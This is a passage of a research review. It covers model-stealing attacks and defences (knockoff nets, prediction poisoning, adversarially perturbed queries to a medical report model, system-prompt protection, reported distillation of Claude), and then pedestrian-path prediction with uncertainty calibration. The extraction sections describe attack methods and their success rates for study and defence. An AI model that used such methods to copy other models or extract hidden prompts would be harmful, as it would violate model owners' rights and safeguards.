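In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), Atli, Szyller and colleagues reproduced the main results and then changed the assumptions. Victim and knockoff had both started from networks trained on ImageNet. When the victim was a small network trained from scratch on traffic signs, the knockoff's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.59 of the victim's. This qualifies the claim that architecture doesn't matter. Switching between two pretrained architectures did little harm to the attack in their tests, so much of its strength seems to come from the shared pretraining.

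They also found a much larger drop in accuracy when the knockoff was trained on top labels alone. The bird knockoff fell from 0.71 of the victim's accuracy to 0.23, while the traffic sign knockoff, with 43 classes, hardly changed (0.94 to 0.93). A single label carries less of the available information when there are hundreds of classes.

Queries with unrelated pictures are also often easy to detect. Atli and colleagues trained a filter to separate them from legitimate queries. It caught 99% of the attacker's queries to the eye-disease and traffic-sign models and 93% of those to the bird model. It worked poorly on the 256-object model, where it caught 63% and wrongly flagged 44% of legitimate queries, because legitimate users of a general classifier also send ordinary pictures.

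The researchers were still concerned, because an attacker who knows what the service is for can collect suitable pictures, which improve the copy and make the queries look like those of ordinary users. They concluded that a service selling large numbers of cheap queries cannot prevent copying, and recommended watermarks that help an owner recognise a stolen model. The attack remains a standard test. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of two extraction methods.

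### Prediction Poisoning

The group's own defence, *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019), alters the probabilities a model returns. It relies on the fact that a thief trains a network on these probabilities, while an honest customer reads them. Training moves a network's parameters in the direction that best reduces its error. The defence replaces the true probabilities y with altered ones ỹ, chosen to turn that direction as far as possible from the correct one while keeping the total change ‖y − ỹ‖₁ within a limit ε.

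The defender can't see the thief's network, so it estimates the directions on a stand-in with random parameters. It finds the class that would mislead training most if given a probability of 100%, then mixes some of that answer into the original one. Suppose the original probabilities for cat, dog and fox are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and "fox" misleads most. Mixing in 30% of "certainly fox" gives 0.56, 0.105 and 0.335. The top answer is still "cat", but a network trained on many such answers learns badly.

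Against a knockoff attack with 50,000 queries, the defence reduced the copy's accuracy from 99.1% to 69.8% on MNIST and from 65.1% to 41.9% on birds. The defended model lost less than one point of accuracy on MNIST and about two points on birds. The defence does more harm to anyone who uses the probabilities themselves, for instance to decide when a person should check the answer, because it distorts them heavily.

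Orekondy and colleagues tried to defeat their own poisoning defense and found that the thief's best response was to ignore the probabilities and train on the top labels. This completely defeated a variant that never changes the top label, while the full version still lowered the copy's accuracy by 9 points. On bird classification, however, returning only the top label lowered the copy's accuracy by as much as 23.4 points. This was about as effective as poisoning and didn't reduce accuracy for honest users, so the case for poisoning is stronger on tasks with few classes.

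Later researchers attacked Prediction Poisoning and improved on it. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) reported that an attack designed for top labels could evade the defence on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, in *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022), replaced the search over single classes with a provably optimal algorithm that disturbs the thief's training more. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) criticised existing defences for reducing accuracy for honest users and requiring heavy computation, and proposed building resistance into the model's parameters instead.

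### Medical reports and hidden prompts

In *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* (2025), Shen, Zhuang, Fritz and colleagues studied how to copy a model that writes radiology reports from chest X-rays. When given unrelated pictures, the model produced short, repetitive reports that rarely mentioned disease, which are poor material for training a copy. The researchers solved this without using any medical images, by adding adversarial perturbations to the pictures so that the model wrote more varied medical reports.

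The attack used 1,500 queries. On one X-ray dataset, the new method scored 15.6 on a measure of clinical content, compared with 12.5 for a plain knockoff and 20.7 for the victim. On another dataset, the best copy reached 99% of the victim's score, but it started as the victim's own model with only the language component reset to a non-medical version, an advantage an outsider wouldn't normally have. The copy built on a general-purpose model reached 74%.

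Shen and colleagues tested no defences. They pointed out that defences that add noise to class probabilities don't suit written reports, and that a hospital cannot accept deliberately less accurate reports.

The group has also worked on protecting a language model's system prompt, the hidden instructions a company writes for its application. ProxyPrompt, which appeared at the language-processing conference ACL in 2026, replaces the prompt with a substitute that preserves the application's behaviour but is little use to someone who extracts it.

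### Copying language models

By 2026, large companies were in dispute over copying models through queries. This is usually called distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Laboratories also do it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

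In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, listed GPT, Gemini and Grok among the copied models, and called distillation the core of these companies' AI development strategy. The volume of queries doesn't establish that distillation is so central. Showing how much the copied answers contributed would require comparing models trained with and without them. Anthropic has an interest in a high estimate, since it sells one of the copied models and uses these cases to argue for export controls on chips.

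The attackers in these campaigns are much more like the one Atli and colleagues worried about than the one in *Knockoff Nets*. Their prompts concern coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, as many customers' prompts do. Anthropic says a single prompt may look harmless, so it looks for repetition across many coordinated accounts.

The defence with the best reported result limits how much a model reveals. A model's written reasoning is useful training material because it contains far more information than the final answer, much as ten probabilities contain more information than a single label. Anthropic restricted access to Claude's reasoning, and distillers now extract 10 to 100 times less of it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported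 an equivalent reduction in harvested data, around 90 to 99%, and called the evidence early. The reduction applies only to new data, so competitors can still train on the millions of answers they collected before.

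## How can a car know when its prediction of a pedestrian's path is unreliable?

A car can run many slightly different versions of its prediction model and treat disagreement between them as a warning. The warning is useful, but the amount of disagreement gives a dependable probability of error only after someone has compared it with actual errors in similar traffic.

Apratim Bhattacharyya led this part of the group's work, which does not involve attacks on the model. A pedestrian's path is hard to predict because the pedestrian could do several different things next.

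### Predicting one second ahead

In *Long-Term On-Board Prediction of People in Traffic Scenes under Uncertainty* (2017), Bhattacharyya, Fritz and Schiele predicted where a pedestrian would appear in a moving car's camera view about one second later. They chose one second because a car at 40 km/h covers roughly its braking distance in that time. The paper appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2018.

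The model predicts bounding boxes, rectangles around the pedestrian in the image. A box moves when the pedestrian walks, but also when the car turns or speeds up, so the model has two streams:

- The odometry stream forecasts the car's speed and steering angle from their recent values and the latest camera image.
- The pedestrian stream takes that forecast, the pedestrian's recent boxes and the car's recent motion, and predicts the next 15 boxes. It also predicts a variance for each box, which is the amount of noise to expect around it.

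Both streams are built from LSTMs, networks that read a sequence step by step and carry a summary forward.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or chance in what the car observes, such as a detector that draws a box slightly too wide. The predicted variance covers this. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more training data could reduce it. To account for it fully, the car would have to average over every plausible set of network weights ω:

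p(future | past) = ∫ p(future | past, ω) p(ω | training data) dω.

Nobody can compute this integral for a network of realistic size, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues approximated it with dropout. They randomly switched off parts of the network during prediction as well as training. Each random pattern gave a different network, and they sampled 50 for each prediction.

For one coordinate, if T sampled networks predict positions bᵢ with noise variances σᵢ², the total uncertainty is

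[ (1/T) Σ bᵢ² − ((1/T) Σ bᵢ)² ] + (1/T) Σ σᵢ².

The expression in brackets is the epistemic part and the last term is the aleatoric part. In an invented example, three networks predict positions of 100, 110 and 120 pixels, each with a noise variance of 25. Their mean is 110 and the squared distances from it are 100, 0 and 100, so the epistemic variance is 66.7. Adding the aleatoric 25 gives 91.7, or a standard deviation of about 9.6 pixels. If all three networks had predicted 110 with a noise variance of 91.7, the total would be the same, but more training data would probably not reduce it.

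### Results on Cityscapes

The researchers tested the model on Cityscapes, a collection of short videos filmed from a car in inner cities. These results are for predicting 15 frames from eight past frames (about half a second). A lower negative log-likelihood means the model gave the true path a higher probability.

| Model | Mean squared error (pixels) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter, which assumes simple linear motion | 1098 | |
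| Plain LSTM | 650 | 7.77 |
| LSTM with predicted noise only | 750 | 5.54 |
| Bayesian LSTM (predicted noise and dropout sampling) | 618 | 4.13 |
| Two-stream Bayesian model | 505 | 3.92 |
| Bayesian LSTM given the car's true motion | 343 | 3.88 |

Most of the gain in accuracy over the plain LSTM came from information about the car's motion. Giving the Bayesian LSTM the car's past speed and steering reduced its error from 618 to 546, and adding a forecast of their future values reduced it to 505. A two-stream model without any uncertainty estimate had an error of 516, close to 505, but its negative log-likelihood was 5.15 instead of 3.92, so the Bayesian treatment improved the uncertainty estimate much more than the prediction.

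The odometry forecast is sometimes badly wrong, for instance at T-junctions, which partly explains the gap between 505 and 343. A self-driving car might close some of that gap by using its own planned path, but a driver-assistance system has to predict what the driver will do.

Predicting noise alone improved the likelihood but raised the error from 650 to 750. Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain that the noise estimate was compensating for the missing epistemic uncertainty. This can happen because the training loss is roughly the squared error divided by the predicted variance, plus the logarithm of that variance, so the network can lower its loss by predicting a larger variance without improving the predicted path. If a prediction is off by 20 pixels, raising the variance from 25 to 400 cuts the loss from 400/25 + ln 25 ≈ 19.2 to 400/400 + ln 400 ≈ 7.0.

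### The "empirical error bound"

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also plotted the largest error at each level of predicted uncertainty. They found that the largest errors rose with the uncertainty and concluded that it gives an "empirical error bound". The pattern was much weaker for the model that predicted only noise, which is good evidence for including both kinds of uncertainty.

But this pattern comes from one test set and doesn't guarantee a bound. The largest error in a sample tends to grow with the sample's size, so another thousand pedestrians could easily include one whose error exceeds the supposed bound. To test the bound, the researchers would have had to set it using one group of pedestrians and check it on another.

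They trace much of the remaining error to noise in the pedestrian detector and to failures of the tracker that links boxes between frames. The same software supplied the "true" boxes, so some of the measured errors may have little to do with the pedestrian's path. No uncertainty formula covers the danger of the detector missing a pedestrian, since the car then gets no prediction and no warning.

### Why averaging futures misleads

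If half the people who have just crossed a road end up 5 metres to the left and half 5 metres to the right, a model trained to minimise squared error predicts the midpoint, where nobody goes.

Bhattacharyya, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Accurate and Diverse Sampling of Sequences*, addressed this with a conditional variational autoencoder, a model that turns an observed path x and a random vector z into a future path. Different vectors should give different futures. Standard training, however, penalises every sampled path for differing from the path y that the person actually took. A sample that turns right incurs a penalty whenever the person turned left, so the samples drift together. The "Best of Many" objective counts only the best of T samples:

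maximise maxᵢ log p(y | zᵢ, x) − log T − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | x)).

During training, a helper network q uses y to choose the vectors. The KL term, which measures the difference between two distributions, keeps them close to the vectors available at prediction time. *Motion Prediction Under Multimodality with Conditional Stochastic Networks* (2017) had already used a loss that penalised only the best guess. That loss had no helper network, and training is noisier without one.

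The test used the Stanford Drone dataset, which contains overhead videos of pedestrians, cyclists and other traffic on a university campus. Compared with standard training, Best of Many reduced the error in predictions four seconds ahead from 5.06 to 4.62 pixels (in images at one-fifth resolution), but increased the error one second ahead from 0.71 to 0.80 pixels.

Dropout sampling, which Bhattacharyya, Fritz and Schiele had used for pedestrians, has the same weakness, as they pointed out in *Bayesian Prediction of Future Street Scenes using Synthetic Likelihoods* (2018). Training requires every sampled network to fit every outcome, so they all predict the midpoint, and the difference between left and right is treated as noise. Epistemic variance can therefore be low even when the prediction is unreliable.

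Their remedy adds a classifier that learns to tell real outcomes from predicted ones. If D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that an outcome is real, the ratio D/(1 − D) serves as a "synthetic likelihood". A network scores well if its prediction is plausible, so one network can predict a left turn and another a right turn.

They tested this on forecasting which parts of a street scene would be road, car, person and so on. Ten frames (0.6 seconds) ahead, the best 5% of predictions scored 47.1 on a standard measure of overlap, a small gain over ordinary dropout (46.1) and a single network without sampling (46.6). All the Bayesian versions were better calibrated than the single network, meaning their predicted probabilities were closer to how often they were right.

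The remedy doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of uncertainty either. It represents uncertainty about which way a person will turn as disagreement between models, the kind that more data should reduce. But even with more data, it may remain impossible to predict which way a particular person will turn.

### What best-of-many scoring rewards

Thiede and Brahma made the main criticism of training and scoring models on only the closest of their guesses, in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* (2019). They argued mathematically that, with enough samples, the loss is lowest when the model's distribution is roughly the square root of the true one, rescaled to add up to 1. If people reach one spot nine times as often as another, the model gives the first spot only about three times the probability of the second. This happens because an extra sample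 barely reduces the error at a popular spot that several samples already cover, while a sample at a rare spot occasionally prevents a very large error.

The square root may not hold exactly here. Thiede and Brahma confirmed the exponent on a one-dimensional bell curve, while a path has many dimensions, and Best of Many has an extra KL term. The objection to the *score* is harder to dismiss, because the score favours spread-out guesses however the model was trained. A car also can't know in advance which of its guesses is best.

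*Haar Wavelet based Block Autoregressive Flows for Trajectories* (Bhattacharyya, Straehle and colleagues, 2020) includes a comparison that supports the criticism. On the Stanford Drone dataset, the best tenth of guesses from a hand-crafted baseline called "Shotgun" had an error of 4.5 at four seconds ahead, compared with 4.6 for Best of Many. Shotgun also had a better negative log-likelihood, 91.6 against 126.6. Thiede and Brahma recommend reporting likelihood alongside the best-guess score, which Bhattacharyya's papers do.

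The 2020 paper's own model is a normalising flow, a reversible transformation between paths and simple random numbers. Because the transformation is reversible, one can calculate the exact probability the model gives to a path, whereas a variational autoencoder provides only a lower bound. To capture long movements, the model splits pairs of positions along a path into averages and differences. For example, it turns positions of 2, 4, 7 and 9 metres into the averages 3 and 8 and the differences −1 and −1 (the first position of each pair minus the pair's average). It then splits the two averages the same way, into an average of 5.5 and a difference of −2.5. The model generates the coarse path first and then the detail, which avoids the build-up of errors from predicting one moment after another.

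Without camera images, its error was 3.3 and its negative log-likelihood was 83.4, compared with 3.6 and 84.5 for a similar flow that lacked this structure. Although the model calculates probabilities exactly, those probabilities can still be wrong.

### Pedestrians who react to the car

All these models had little data on how pedestrians and cars respond to each other. Bhattacharyya, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2021), in *Euro-PVI*, recorded such encounters in Brussels and Leuven, with 6,177 pedestrian and 1,581 cyclist paths. Most of these people came within about 8 metres of the car. In nuScenes, a widely used dataset from North America and Asia, most stayed more than about 20 metres away.

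Their model shares its random vectors between road users, so one person's sampled path depends on everyone else's. Three seconds ahead, the best of its 20 predictions was off by 0.51 metres on Euro-PVI, compared with 0.54 for Trajectron++, the strongest earlier model in the test. Leaving out interactions with the car raised the error on Euro-PVI to 0.53 metres but did not change the rounded error on nuScenes.

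Moving to a different place mattered more. The same model, trained on nuScenes and tested on Euro-PVI, had an error of 0.61 metres. Even when the model was trained on Euro-PVI, its errors there were largest when people were closest to the car, where a mistake is most dangerous.

### Motion prediction and calibration in 2025 and 2026

According to Yao's *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026), learned models still dominate. They typically predict several futures and assign each a probability. Newer models increasingly predict all road users jointly, because separate predictions can put two people in the same place. Some use diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a traffic scene. *DD-MDN* (2026) applies diffusion to human paths and self-calibrates its uncertainty.

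Best-of-many scoring is still common. One standard benchmark, Argoverse 2, counts a miss only if all of a model's guesses are more than 2 metres from the true position. Yao warns that such scores, and tests on data like the training data, can hide implausible predictions and poor performance on other kinds of data.

Many researchers now use conformal prediction for calibration, a separate check that the 2018 error bound lacked. A developer might sort the model's errors on 99 cases it was not trained on and find that the 90th smallest is 0.8 metres. A circle of that radius around each new prediction will then contain the person's true position at least 90% of the time on average, provided the new cases come from the same conditions.

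The 90% is an average over all pedestrians, so the circle could be too small for most people who are about to turn. Scaling the region by the model's own uncertainty can reduce this problem. If calibration showed that two standard deviations were enough, the margin in the invented example above would be about 19 pixels. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with conformal prediction for vehicles on highways. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) argues that calibrating afterwards does not improve the quality of the uncertainty regions, and favours predictors that are well calibrated from the start.

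In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), conformal regions contained the true path 90.9% of the time on average, against a target of 90%, in pedestrian scenes that the model had not trained on. However, the calibration used half of each new scene's test data, so the result is better evidence for recalibrating in each new place than for reusing an old calibration. In another test, regions calibrated on slow vehicles covered 99.8% of fast ones, so they were safe but larger than necessary. A shift towards less predictable traffic could instead make the regions too small.

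*When Environments Shift* (2026) addresses such changes by making the regions large enough to cover any shift up to a chosen size. The guarantee depends on choosing that size correctly.

The car can also cause the shift. If it starts to brake earlier because its uncertainty regions have grown, pedestrians may cross more boldly, and the old calibration no longer fits. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) therefore repeatedly runs the planner, records how others respond and recalibrates, until the regions stabilize. The early rounds use regions that may still be wrong, so they should be run in simulation or closely supervised trials.
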